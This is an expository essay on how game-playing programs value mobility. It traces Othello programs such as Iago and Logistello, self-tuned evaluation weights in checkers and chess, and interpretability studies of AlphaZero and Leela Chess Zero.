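In January 1981, The Moor played Iago at a tournament for Othello programs in Santa Cruz. Iago, written by Rosenbloom, won all eight of its games there. The Moor led this one by 32 discs to 2 after 30 moves but lost 51–13. Rosenbloom (1982) explains in *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* that nothing stopped Iago from flipping The Moor's discs back, and that The Moor had so few moves to choose from that Iago could largely dictate where it played.

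A large lead in discs can leave a player short of moves, because every move has to flip an enemy disc. When Black has only two discs, White has almost nothing to flip, while Black has 32 possible targets. In chess, extra material usually brings extra moves, so Slater had to exclude games with a material lead. In Othello, a player with more discs tends to have fewer moves, so extra moves are unlikely to be a by-product of a lead in discs, though they could still be a by-product of better play in general.

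*Othello*, a strategy book by the 2001 world champion (Rose, 2005), shows how a novice gets into this kind of trouble. Columns run from a to h and rows from 1 to 8, starting at the top left. The novice, playing White, chooses a3 because it flips seven discs. Black replies at a2, which leaves White only one legal move, b2, diagonally next to the corner. Black then takes the corner at a1. A few moves later, Black plays a7 and leaves White with only b7, which gives up the corner at a8 as well.

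### Bad moves and missed turns

Rose's novice loses because he has to make bad moves. A player with a legal move can't pass. If passing would be better than any legal move, the player is in zugzwang.

In *Keyano Unplugged*, which describes his Othello program, Brockington (1997) notes that passing is often better than moving. In one position, White would probably rather have passed than played b2. Having one legal move can therefore be worse than having none, even though a simple count of moves would score it higher.

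A player can also lose because he has no legal moves and the opponent keeps moving. In June 1980, an early version of Iago played Hiroshi Inoue, then the world champion. Near the end, Inoue made six moves in a row, including two corners, while Iago had to pass. Inoue won 43–21. Passing is especially harmful at this stage because the opponent can fill the remaining squares with discs that will never change colour. In games between people, according to Brockington, this commonly happens when the weaker player loses access to one region of the board and the stronger player saves his moves there until the weaker player has to pass.

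The early Iago gave each square a value, with corners worth the most, and compared the total values of the squares that each side held. It did not measure mobility. It won three games, lost one and drew one against the other programs, but lost to both human entrants. The version that won all its games seven months later did measure mobility, but Rosenbloom had also improved other parts of the program and moved it to a different computer, so the improvement is only suggestive evidence that measuring mobility helped. Search depth alone does not explain success in 1980, since the two weakest programs searched seven or eight plies and the better ones only four or five.

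### Stable discs and frontier discs

A stable disc is one the opponent can never flip, such as a disc in a corner. The opponent can flip an edge disc only along its edge, so the disc is also stable if it sits next to a stable disc of the same colour on that edge. The next disc of that colour along the edge is then stable too, so one corner can secure a whole side of the board.

This makes corners valuable, but a good player will sometimes give one up. In the first game of the 1980 world championship match, Jonathan Cerf, playing Black, moved to g2, next to the empty corner at h1. His opponent, Takuya Mimura, took the corner and secured the right side. That let Cerf secure the top and left sides, and he won 44–20. Iago gave up three corners in its win over The Moor.

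A frontier disc is one next to an empty square. Frontier discs give the opponent something to flip, so a player with many of them tends to give the opponent more moves. In its game against Iago, Reversi Challenger, another program at Santa Cruz, built a wall of frontier discs along the top of its position. Iago could then choose among several moves across the wall, but Reversi Challenger had no moves in the top half of the board until Iago broke through. After move 32, every move available to Reversi Challenger gave up a corner, and Iago won 60–3.

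Trying to hold as few discs as possible can leave a player short of safe moves, even though fewer discs usually mean fewer frontier discs. In a position given by Rosenbloom, Black has only 7 discs to White's 39, but both of Black's legal moves let White take a corner. Every move needs one of the player's own discs at the far end of a line of enemy discs, and a few badly placed discs may provide very few such lines.

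### How Iago scored a position

Iago combined these ideas in an evaluation function with four components:

score = E × edge stability + 36 × internal stability + C × current mobility + 99 × potential mobility

Each component ranges from −1000 to +1000. E and C depend on the move number, m:

- E = 312 + 6.24m
- C = 50 + 2m up to move 25, and 75 + m from then on

The two formulas for C both give 100 at move 25, so the weight does not jump.

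| Component | Weight at move 10 | Weight at move 25 | Weight at move 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge stability | 374 | 468 | 593 |
| Internal stability | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Current mobility | 70 | 100 | 120 |
| Potential mobility | 99 | 99 | 99 |

Rosenbloom set the weights by judgement, then played a limited number of variations against each other and kept the best. He describes the edge weight as almost an order of magnitude greater than any other, but it is only about four or five times the next largest. Even so, mobility could decide many of Iago's moves, because neither side usually had much of an edge advantage until the middle of the game. Against Reversi Challenger, Iago's edge score rose sharply only after move 30, when its lead in legal moves began to win it the edges.

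For current mobility, Iago used the formula

1000 × (p − o) / (p + o + 2)

where p is the player's count and o is the opponent's, and dropped any fraction. Rosenbloom wanted 4 moves against 1 to score higher than 15 against 11, although the second lead is larger by simple subtraction. Putting those numbers into the formula gives:

- 4 against 1: 1000 × 3/7 = 428
- 15 against 11: 1000 × 4/28 = 142

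Iago actually counted a square as two if only one player could move there. If both could, it counted as one for each, because Rosenbloom assumed that each had an even chance of getting there first. If the players shared no squares, 4 moves against 1 would become 8 against 2 and score 500, while 15 against 11 would become 30 against 22 and score 148.

Apart from the added 2, this score depends only on the ratio between the two counts, as the preferences of random minimaxing do. Brockington found a similar relationship when he used sample positions to estimate the value of different amounts of mobility. His curve looked logarithmic, with an additional option worth much more to a player who had few. Subtracting the logarithm of one side's mobility from that of the other's also gives a score that depends on the ratio.

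### Potential mobility in practice

Iago estimated future moves from three measurements: the number of the opponent's frontier discs, the number of empty squares next to the opponent's discs, and the total when each of those squares is counted once for every opponent's disc it touches. Suppose White has discs on d3 and e3, all of row 2 is empty, and discs fill the other neighbouring squares. For these two discs, Black's first two measurements are 2 frontier discs and 4 empty squares (c2, d2, e2 and f2). The third is 6, because each white disc touches three of those squares.

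None of these measurements accounts for whether Black has the disc he needs at the far end of a line. Iago often had one anyway because it took edge squares greedily. When Rosenbloom tried less greedy edge values, Iago handled the edges better but lacked the end discs it needed for legal moves, and the change caused more problems than it solved.

Rosenbloom also applied the measurements to the second game between Cerf and Mimura. Each lead in legal moves followed a peak in potential mobility, which suggests that potential mobility can predict legal moves. But Mimura's early lead in potential mobility never became a lead in legal moves, and he lost 43–21. It is hard to judge from one game how reliable the prediction is.

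### Eleven legal moves, seven of them bad

Iago nearly lost one game at Santa Cruz because it counted every legal move as equally useful. At move 42 against a program called Aldaron, Iago had eleven legal moves, but seven of them immediately gave up a corner. Its evaluation was favourable until move 40 because it had so many moves, then fell sharply when the search reached the point where Iago would have to play a bad one. Aldaron was on course to win 34–30 until it made a mistake at move 59, and Iago won by that score instead. Rosenbloom wrote that Iago had in some sense won the tournament by a fluke.

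Only the acceptable moves mattered at move 42, and there were at most four. Rosenbloom uses "acceptable" loosely, for moves without disastrous consequences, and admits a rigorous definition is difficult. A program could identify the disastrous moves by searching below each one, but doing this at every leaf of the search tree would take far too long. Aldaron used a fixed list of acceptable and unacceptable squares. Rosenbloom planned to add a second move count to Iago that left out moves that immediately give up a corner.

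Both shortcuts lead to mistakes. A fixed list that marked g2 as bad would have ruled out Cerf's winning idea in 1980. Unacceptable moves can also become acceptable later. For instance, once either player holds the h1 corner, playing g2 no longer gives it away. A player with several such moves in reserve may be able to use one when his other safe moves run out.

A player can also have several acceptable moves but few real choices. Brockington points out that moves concentrated in one part of the board are likely to interfere with one another, since playing one may remove another. Keyano therefore scored mobility in each quarter of the board as well as over the whole board. It also looked for parity, the advantage of making the last move in a region or in the game.

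### What happened to the mobility term

Counting legal moves was slow. In Iago it took 3.4 milliseconds for each player, compared with 0.5 milliseconds for everything else in the evaluation function. BILL, an Othello program that Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan developed in the 1980s, saved time by looking up each row, column and diagonal in tables prepared in advance. The tables gave the number of directions in which a player could flip discs, so a move that flipped discs in three directions counted three times. Brockington found that an exact count correlated only marginally better than this approximation with the final difference in discs, so he used BILL's method in Keyano.

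BILL also learned how to combine its features, using positions labelled as wins or losses. Lee and Mahajan (1988), in *A pattern classification approach to evaluation function learning*, used Bayesian statistics to estimate the probability of winning from a position's features, taking account of correlations between them. These correlations matter for mobility because a player with more moves often has better edges too, and a program that ignored the overlap could count the same advantage twice.

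Buro (1995), in *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions*, compared BILL's method with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Here each x is a feature, such as mobility, and each b is its learned weight. In 200 games, a version of Buro's program Logistello that used logistic regression scored 61.8% against a version that used BILL's method.

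Buro warns against learning weights only from games between strong players. Such players all know which features matter and protect them, so those features hardly vary in their games, and a statistical method may give them very small weights. A small learned weight on mobility could mean that mobility hardly matters or that neither player neglected it. Buro used about 60,000 games between early programs, many from unbalanced openings, so that his data included plenty of mistakes.

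The 1995 version of Logistello had thirteen features, including two measures of mobility. Its later evaluation function, which Buro (2000) describes in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*, had no separate mobility term. It used patterns, which are fixed groups of squares such as a row, a diagonal or a block in the corner. A row of eight squares has 3^8 = 6,561 possible arrangements, because each square is black, white or empty, and the program stored a weight for each one. It scored a position by adding the weights for all the patterns and a simple term for parity. The function had about 1.2 million weights, fitted to several million positions from games the program played against itself. With this function, Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0 in 1997.

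Logistello no longer had an explicit mobility term. Buro still listed mobility among the most important features in Othello, but said the patterns for rows, columns and diagonals covered it. Whether a move flips discs along a line depends only on what is in that line, and Logistello's patterns included every line long enough for a flip. Its weights could therefore reproduce the difference between the two players' BILL counts exactly. They could also give less credit for a move into a dangerous square, which Iago's count could not do.

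Some evidence for mobility comes from programs that started without a mobility term. Buro reports a 1993 experiment in which David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks by having them play against fixed Othello programs. The best network evolved to favor mobility and, searching only one ply, won 70% of its games against a program that searched three plies but did not measure mobility. However, a network that evolves against fixed opponents may partly be adapting to their particular weaknesses.

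According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Othello programmers still often use explicit mobility terms, alongside patterns and values for individual squares. These terms have less of the game to cover than they did in Iago's time. According to *OLIVAW* (2021), a paper on a program built without human knowledge of Othello strategy, leading programs search every possibility for the last 20 to 30 moves and play them perfectly, while Iago could usually do this only for about the last 13 to 15.

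Takizawa claims to have solved Othello and found that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. His program follows a table of results until 36 squares remain empty, then uses Edax to search to the end. He does not describe the terms in Edax's evaluation function, so his result does not show whether its estimates explicitly include mobility. The program guarantees at least a draw, but it may fail to punish an opponent's mistake. A measure of mobility could help it choose between two drawing moves, since a human opponent with one safe reply is more likely to go wrong than one with six.

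## How much is mobility worth to chess programs that tune themselves?

The weight a program learns for mobility depends on what else it measures, so no single figure applies to all programs. A count of legal moves adds little to an evaluation function that already rewards open files, central pieces and safe kings. In the best-documented early experiment, a checkers program discarded its plain move counts but gave large weights to terms that combined mobility with another feature.

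### Ten moves for a pawn

Shannon gave mobility a weight of 0.1, so ten extra legal moves offset one pawn, 30 a knight or bishop, 50 a rook and 90 a queen. He thought an experiment should settle such values.

Judging by the opening, a tenth of a pawn per legal move can be too much. White starts with 20 legal moves. Advancing the pawn in front of the king two squares opens lines for the queen and a bishop and gives White 30 moves, while Black still has 20. Shannon's formula then puts White a full pawn ahead. If Black makes the matching move, both sides have 29 moves and the lead is gone, whereas an extra pawn is much harder to cancel.

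### How programs tune their weights

Shannon proposed a second, higher-level program that would make small changes to the weights and keep those that won the most games. He doubted that the methods known in 1950 were practical.

The value of mobility is hard to measure partly because it takes many games to detect small differences in strength. Programmers measure playing strength in Elo points, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of about 64%. If two equal programs draw about four games in ten, chance can easily shift the measured difference by 70 points in a 60-game match, or by 27 points in a 400-game match. NCM, a website that tests development versions of Stockfish, plays each one 20,000 times against Stockfish 14, which cuts the margin to about 4 points. A small change to a mobility weight could easily be worth less than that.

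Other methods get more information from each game. Regression, which Buro used in Othello, can fit the weights to moves as well as positions. Gomboc and colleagues report that the team behind Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, fitted its weights to the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games. The team found that agreeing with grandmasters more often did not necessarily make the program play better.

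Temporal-difference learning, the method behind TD-Gammon, adjusts a program's weights so that its scores for successive positions agree more closely. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver used a version of it on KnightCap, a chess program that improved from beginner to strong master by playing people online. They attributed part of the improvement to sensible starting values for the pieces and to KnightCap facing stronger opponents as it improved. Many weights changed at once, so the improvement does not show how much mobility contributed.

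Genetic search takes a population of weight sets, discards those that play badly, then mixes and randomly alters the rest to produce new ones. Kendall and Whitwell used this method to evolve chess programs of intermediate strength from poor ones, though Gomboc and colleagues note that gradient-based methods usually need much less time.

### What Samuel's checkers program kept

In checkers, a player who cannot move loses, so mobility is closer to the winning condition than it is in chess, although nearly all games end because one side has lost all its pieces. In 1959, Arthur Samuel described a checkers program that tuned its own evaluation function. The function had a fixed term for the lead in pieces and 16 adjustable terms, which the program chose from a list of 38.

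The program learned after each of its moves:

1. It stored the score of the current position, with the value of every term.
2. On its next turn, it searched ahead and calculated a new score by minimax.
3. It subtracted the old score from the new one. A positive difference suggested that the old score had been too low.
4. For each term, it noted whether the term's contribution had the same sign as this difference.
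5. It updated a running correlation, C, for each term.
6. It converted the correlations into weights.

The update in step 5 amounts to

new C = old C + (s − old C) / N

where s is +1 if the signs agreed and −1 if they did not. N starts at 16 and never exceeds 256, so recent moves always have some effect. If C is 0.40, one more agreement raises it to 0.4375 when N is 16, but only to about 0.402 when N is 256.

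An opponent's blunder could also make the new score higher than the old one. Samuel therefore made the program change its correlations less after positive differences than after negative ones. If a term repeatedly ranked last, the program moved it to a reserve list and tried another.

Three terms on Samuel's list measured mobility directly. Total mobility was the number of squares a side could move to, ignoring jumps. Denial was the number of those squares where the opponent could capture the piece without losing one in return. Undenied mobility was total mobility minus denial, or the number of safe squares.

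Samuel also paired some of these measures with each other or with control of the centre. Each pair produced four yes-or-no terms: both conditions hold, only one holds, only the other holds, or neither does. After 42 games, six of the twelve leading terms came from such pairs:

| Term | Measures it combines | Correlation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC 2 | Undenied mobility and centre control | 0.45 | −2^18 |
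| MOC 4 | Undenied mobility and centre control | 0.35 | −2^14 |
| MODE 3 | Undenied mobility and denial | 0.33 | −2^13 |
| DEMMO | Denial and total mobility | 0.27 | −2^11 |
| MODE 2 | Undenied mobility and denial | 0.19 | −2^8 |
| MOC 3 | Undenied mobility and centre control | 0.10 | +2^4 |

Samuel counted the moves available to the side about to play but credited the result to the other side. The minus signs can therefore be penalties for leaving the opponent mobile, and do not mean that mobility was harmful.

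The program discarded total mobility after 608 adjustments and undenied mobility after 707. They may have become redundant once the paired terms captured the same information. The order of the leading terms is less certain, because the program had adjusted MOC 2 only 84 times. Samuel warned that he had not run enough games to show that the method would settle on the best weights.

The weights also exaggerate the differences between terms. In Samuel's list, each weight is a power of two whose exponent is about 40 times the term's correlation. The correlation of MOC 2 is 4.5 times that of MOC 3, but its weight is 16,384 times as large.

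### Learning from masters' moves

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel tuned the program on about 150,000 positions from published games. For each term, he compared the move in the book with the other legal moves and calculated

C = (L − H) / (L + H)

L is the number of alternatives that scored lower than the book move on that term, and H is the number that scored higher. Samuel used C directly as the weight. He divided the game into six phases by the number of pieces left and listed the 19 largest of the 31 weights for each phase.

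Undenied mobility appears only in the second phase, where its weight of 0.05 is the smallest of the 19. This weight means the book move scored higher on undenied mobility in 52.5% of the comparisons where the values differed. Control of the back row has a weight of 0.36 in the same phase, which corresponds to 68%.

Related terms mattered more near the end of the game. The weight of UNDEN went from −0.07 in the fourth phase to −0.22 in the fifth and −0.41 in the sixth, while that of DENYS rose from 0.09 to 0.20 and then 0.40. Judging by their names, these terms seem to count the opponent's safe and unsafe squares. If so, masters cared more about restricting the opponent as pieces left the board, which makes sense because a player who has no move loses.

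Samuel measured each term separately, so overlapping terms could count the same advantage twice. He tried to fix this with signature tables, which store a learned value for each combination of several features. A safe move could then be worth more in one kind of position than in another. After about 184,000 book moves, the tables rated the book move above 74% of the alternatives, compared with 63% for a weighted sum of the same 27 features. The comparison tests all the features together, so it does not show how much of the improvement involved mobility.

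Terms with small weights can even make a program play worse. Samuel took the six worst moves from a series of games in which the program used 15 terms, then had it choose again using only the ten terms with the largest weights. It chose distinctly better moves in two of the six positions. Using 20 terms did not help in any of the six. Samuel suspected that many weak terms together could occasionally outweigh a useful one, and a mobility term with a weight of 0.05 would be one of those weak terms.

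### Tuning Crafty to agree with experts

Gomboc and colleagues tuned Hyatt's program Crafty to rank positions in the same order as human experts. They drew on 649,698 positions from *Chess Informant*, a series of books in which strong players sort positions into seven categories, from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. To measure agreement, they used a statistic called Kendall's τ:

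τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose experts think White has a good position in A, the sides are equal in B, and Black is slightly better in C. A program scores the positions +0.8, −0.2 and +0.1. It ranks A above the other two, as the experts do, but puts B and C in the wrong order, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Now suppose White has ten more moves than Black in B, while the two sides have equal mobility in A and C. Raising the mobility weight by 0.05 raises the score of B to +0.3. All three pairs are then in the right order, and τ is 1.

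The actual procedure repeated this kind of test with 32,768 positions, or about 537 million pairs:

1. Calculate τ with the current weights.
2. Raise one weight slightly, initially by about 1%, and calculate τ again.
3. Lower the same weight by the same amount and calculate τ again.
4. Choose a new value from the three results. If τ rises steadily in one direction, move the weight that way. If it peaks in between, fit a parabola and move to the top.
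5. Do this for every weight, then start again from the new set.

None of the eleven tuned weights was for mobility. The closest was a bonus for a rook on an open file. The table shows this bonus and some of the other weights in hundredths of a pawn. Every weight started at 50 in the first run and at Crafty's own value in the other two. The last run also used roughly equal numbers of positions from each expert category.

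| Feature | Crafty's value | Tuned from 50 | Tuned from Crafty's values | Same, with balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | 300 | 294 | 279 | 291 |
| Knight | 300 | 287 | 274 | 290 |
| Rook on an open file | 24 | 42 | 26 | 40 |
| Rook on the seventh rank | 30 | 35 | 33 | 38 |
| Rook behind a passed pawn | 40 | 34 | 36 | 18 |

The open-file bonus gives a rough idea of what a rook's extra moves are worth. A rook on the first rank has no forward moves if its own pawn stands directly in front of it, and up to seven if the file is clear. Spreading the tuned bonus of 26 to 42 over seven moves gives 0.04 to 0.06 of a pawn per move. If only four of the squares are useful, the figure is about 0.07 to 0.1, close to Shannon's weight. These estimates may be too high, because the bonus also covers other benefits, such as the chance to invade the opponent's side of the board.

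With every weight at 50, Crafty scored 2.4% in 400 games against its normal version, a deficit of about 650 Elo points. After 300 rounds of tuning, it scored 51%. Most of the deficit probably came from valuing a bishop or knight at half a pawn, so the recovery is weak evidence about the smaller terms. τ kept rising after round 300, but play did not improve.

### Why a weight is a poor measure of importance

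The largest weight in Shannon's formula is 200, for the king, but it contributes nothing in an ordinary position because both sides have a king. A term's importance depends on both its weight and how much its value varies. A lead of five moves adds half a pawn to Shannon's score, which is more than many features with larger weights add in most positions.

Overlap between features causes a more serious problem. Suppose a rook on an open file always had exactly five more moves than a rook elsewhere, and mobility never varied for any other reason. A program could value the open file at half a pawn in any of these ways:

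| Weight per move | Open-file bonus | Total value of the open file |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three versions would play identically, so no number of games could show which weights were right. Real features overlap less completely, but a tuning method may still divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily. Shannon listed mobility and rooks on open files as separate features, even though he described the second as part of a more general principle that greater mobility is better.

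Samuel deliberately included two terms, Exchange and Recapture, with identical definitions. By the end of the 42 games, the program had discarded Exchange but kept Recapture. Dropping Exchange does not show that exchanges were unimportant, and dropping the plain mobility terms is equally weak evidence against mobility.

Overlapping terms can drift together, as two of Crafty's king-safety weights did. The scaling weight multiplied king safety as a whole, and the asymmetry weight set how differently the program treated its own king and the opponent's. In the second run, the scaling weight rose from 100 to 362 and the asymmetry weight fell from −40 to −132. Together, these changes made Crafty give great weight to its own king's safety and almost none to the opponent's, and it played worse. In the run with a balanced sample, the weights finished at 97 and −42, close to their starting values.

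Mobility overlaps with material and king safety too. A queen in the middle of an empty board has 27 moves, which would add 2.7 pawns to its value of 9 under Shannon's formula. Gomboc and colleagues describe an experiment in which Beal and Smith used temporal-difference learning to find piece values for a program with no positional terms. Those values presumably had to cover each piece's usual mobility as well. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Evaluation of Pieces*, some programs do not score queen mobility, and some versions of Fruit instead reward a queen for being close to the enemy king.

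A match between a program and a copy without its mobility terms would better measure how important those terms are. The programmer would first have to retune the copy's other weights, because they can partly compensate for the missing terms. Neither Samuel nor Gomboc and colleagues report such a test, so their results can't show how many rating points mobility is worth. Schaeffer's figure of "about a ply" is closer to the right kind of measurement, though King doubted it.

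### From Stockfish's tables to a neural network

With a single weight per move, every move also counts the same, whichever piece makes it. Stockfish avoided this by using a table for each type of piece, with a separate entry for every possible number of squares. In a September 2013 note reproduced by NCM, Stockfish developer Marco Costalba gives the maximum as 8 squares for a knight, 13 for a bishop, 14 for a rook and 27 for a queen. Each table also has an entry for zero squares, which makes 66 entries in total.

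With a table, a program can penalize a piece heavily for losing its last few moves while rewarding an already active piece only slightly for gaining one more. In one later version, the middlegame bonus for a queen rose from 79 to 108 internal units between 19 and 21 squares, but only from 108 to 116 between 21 and 27. As in the calculations with random scores, each extra choice helps less than the one before.

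Programmers often add special penalties for trapped pieces. The Chessprogramming Wiki lists one for a bishop caught behind enemy pawns at the edge of the board and another for a rook shut in by its own uncastled king. These are effectively mobility terms, so a program that has them needs a smaller penalty in its general mobility table.

Stockfish's developers have since replaced the hand-written evaluation with a neural network. Anyone could look up the value the old program gave a knight's fourth available square, although overlap made the number hard to interpret. The network has no such entry, and its response to mobility is spread over many weights that also respond to material, pawns and kings. Researchers therefore have to infer that response from the network's internal activity or from how its scores change between similar positions.

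## Do self-taught chess networks value mobility?

AlphaZero's network probably values mobility. It predicts better results for positions with more mobility, even after accounting for material, although nobody gave the program a mobility term. However, this evidence is only correlational, and experiments that alter a network's internal activity have produced more evidence about attack and defence than about mobility.

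### How AlphaZero learns without a mobility term

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network's input includes the recent positions of the pieces and a few details such as castling rights, but not the number of legal moves available. Its policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, and its value output predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search uses both outputs to decide which lines to explore most often.

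McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, followed a network through a million training steps. The training repeated this cycle:

1. The program plays games against itself, running 800 search simulations before each move.
2. It chooses among the moves that the search visited most, with some randomness early in the game.
3. Training adjusts the policy output towards the search's visit counts and the value output towards the final result.
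4. After every 1,000 training steps, the updated network takes over the self-play games.

Nothing in this cycle rewards mobility. If the value output is still higher for positions with more mobility, then mobility, or something correlated with it, must have predicted results in the program's own games.

Self-play also partly answers Turing's laundry objection, because AlphaZero acts on its own predictions. If it overrated useless mobility, it would aim for positions that had it, win no more often, and learn to lower its predictions for them. The correction is imperfect, because mobility that usually comes with some other advantage would still predict wins.

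The network that Stockfish adopted in 2020 does not provide such independent evidence. According to *Chess AI* (2021), Stockfish's developers trained it to predict the program's hand-written evaluation after a moderately deep search. That evaluation included mobility tables, so any preference the network had for mobility could have come from them.

### Looking for mobility inside the network

Concept probing tests whether a simple regression can recover a human concept from a network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers, each with 16,384 activations. For mobility, McGrath and colleagues used the mobility score from Stockfish 8, which depends on how many squares each side's pieces attack. They calculated it for positions from human games and looked for weights that would reproduce it:

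predicted mobility = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄

Each z is an activation and each w is its weight. The regression, or probe, does not change the network. McGrath and colleagues fitted each probe to 100,000 positions, with a penalty for large weights that pushed most of them to zero, and tested it on 30,000 others. They scored it with r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. If guessing the average gives a total squared error of 100 and the probe gives 25, r² is 0.75.

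Repeating this at every layer and at many stages of training shows where and when a concept becomes easy to recover. As controls, they tried to recover each concept from the raw board and from an untrained network, and to fit probes to random numbers.

In the journal version of the study, McGrath and colleagues (2022) report that accuracy for many concepts stays low until about 32,000 training steps. From then on, it rises quickly through the early layers and levels off after about the tenth. The main text gives no separate accuracy figure for mobility. For Stockfish's total score, which includes mobility, r² exceeds 0.75 after ten layers from 64,000 steps onwards.

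It makes sense that mobility would take several layers to calculate, because each step combines information only from neighbouring squares. The network has to build up a bishop's long diagonal gradually. When McGrath and colleagues broke the activations into simpler patterns, one in the first layer showed diagonal moves of up to three squares. Another, in the third layer, appeared to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which they suggest the network uses to work out exchanges.

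Material behaves differently. A probe can recover a simple count of one side's pieces from the board itself, even before training. Stockfish's more elaborate material score, which takes position into account, becomes harder to recover from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. The network may use this information early on and then discard it, or store it in a form that a simple regression can't recover.

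### Mobility and the predicted result

A second regression comes closer to the question of whether AlphaZero values mobility. McGrath and colleagues tried to reproduce the network's value output, v, from six Stockfish scores: material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and imbalance (which compares the two sides' combinations of pieces). The formula was

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + … + w₆c₆ + b)

Each c is one of the six scores, and tanh keeps the predicted value between −1 and +1. If the weight on mobility were 0.3 and b were zero, a mobility lead of one standard deviation in an otherwise level position would give a predicted value of 0.29.

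They divided each score by its standard deviation before fitting the weights, which makes the weights easier to compare than those in hand-written programs. Because they fitted all six weights together, the mobility weight does not simply reflect having more pieces. In this respect the regression resembles Slater's comparison of games with equal material.

| Training steps | Development |
|---|---|
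| About 16,000 | Material begins to predict the value output |
| From about 32,000 | Mobility, king safety and threats also predict it |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The program adopts standard opening moves |
| About 128,000 | The values of the pieces settle near those in chess books |

The date for mobility is approximate, as elsewhere in the study McGrath and colleagues say it appears gradually in the value output between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps. In either case material comes first, which they find plausible because a program needs a rough estimate of piece values before it can benefit from moving the pieces well.

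Space received a low weight and emerged late, but it may still matter. Slater found that space overlaps with mobility, so the regression may have attributed most of their shared effect to mobility. The overlap may be smaller here, since Stockfish's space score counts safe squares near the player's own side of the board, while Slater counted squares in the opponent's half.

The opening moves also suggest that the network responds to more than the number of legal moves. During the period of rapid change, AlphaZero adopted two-square advances of the king's and queen's pawns. Moving the king's pawn only one square would give White almost as many legal moves on the next turn, but the two-square advance also takes space in the centre, which a count of legal moves doesn't measure.

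### When information is present but not used

A successful probe shows that mobility can be calculated from the activations, but not that the network uses it. AlphaZero would need much of this information even if mobility had no value. Its policy output covers 4,672 possible moves and must put most of the probability on legal ones, so the network has to compute where the pieces can go. A probe could then estimate mobility by adding up that information, whether or not the value output does the same.

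McGrath and colleagues also warn that a probe cannot distinguish a concept from something closely correlated with it. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of AlphaZero in the board game Hex, uses a control for a related problem, which is that a probe might succeed on almost anything. The control rearranges the cells of every board in the same random way and trains a second probe on the scrambled boards. If the first probe scored 90% and the second 70%, only the 20-point difference would count as evidence for the concept. This control still doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

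Similarly, the value regression shows that the value output rises with mobility, but the network might be responding to safer or better-placed pieces that also have more moves. Changing the position would not easily separate these explanations, since giving a bishop more moves might mean advancing a pawn, which also changes the pawn structure.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Probing can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts without defining them first in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior lines from the same search, then looked for a direction in the network's activations along which positions in the preferred line scored consistently higher.

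The researchers kept a concept only if it passed two tests. Examples of it had to help another AI program improve at similar positions, and it had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. For the second test, they compared 17,184 positions from each source. In two late layers, activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent ways than those from human games.

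Four of the world's leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's choices, along with part of its search as an explanation, and tried again. In the preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues report results suggesting that the grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. With only four participants, it is hard to say how widely the result applies.

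One concept is close to flexibility. Schut and colleagues describe it roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it. In the example position, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and begins moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This reduces the immediate pressure and gives Black time, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

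The plan depends on pieces being able to change targets over several moves, which a count of currently available moves would largely miss. However, it is one example, chosen because it was unusual. The novelty test tends to remove concepts that human players already use, such as mobility, so mobility's absence from the discovered concepts would not be evidence that AlphaZero ignores it.

### Material given up for activity

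A sacrifice gives up material for some other benefit, such as more active pieces or an attack. Sacrifices are useful for studying mobility because the player's extra moves cannot come from extra pieces. In *Game Changer* (2019), the chess writers Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied AlphaZero's games against Stockfish 8. McGrath and colleagues cite the book for the observation that the two programs treat material imbalances differently. This observation is based on an expert reading of selected games and does not measure how much material AlphaZero will give up for mobility.

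Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, also assessed random samples of 100 games between successive versions of AlphaZero, before seeing the results from the probes. In his view, the version at 32,000 training steps had a solid grasp of material but sometimes underestimated attacks and long-term sacrifices by the version at 64,000. The version at 128,000 was better at judging which attacks would fail, and could accept a sacrifice, defend and win with the extra material. Kramnik's main themes were material and king safety, not mobility.

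His reading partly agrees with the regressions, in which material also came before king safety. But a sacrifice in a game does not prove that the network values activity above material, because the search may have found that the attack wins. A recent study of a similar program shows how large the effect of search can be.

### Experiments on Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that learns by AlphaZero's method. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations at each layer of one of its networks into move probabilities. In some puzzles, the correct move had the highest probability at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. About 57% of these "forgotten" puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the puzzles the network solved.

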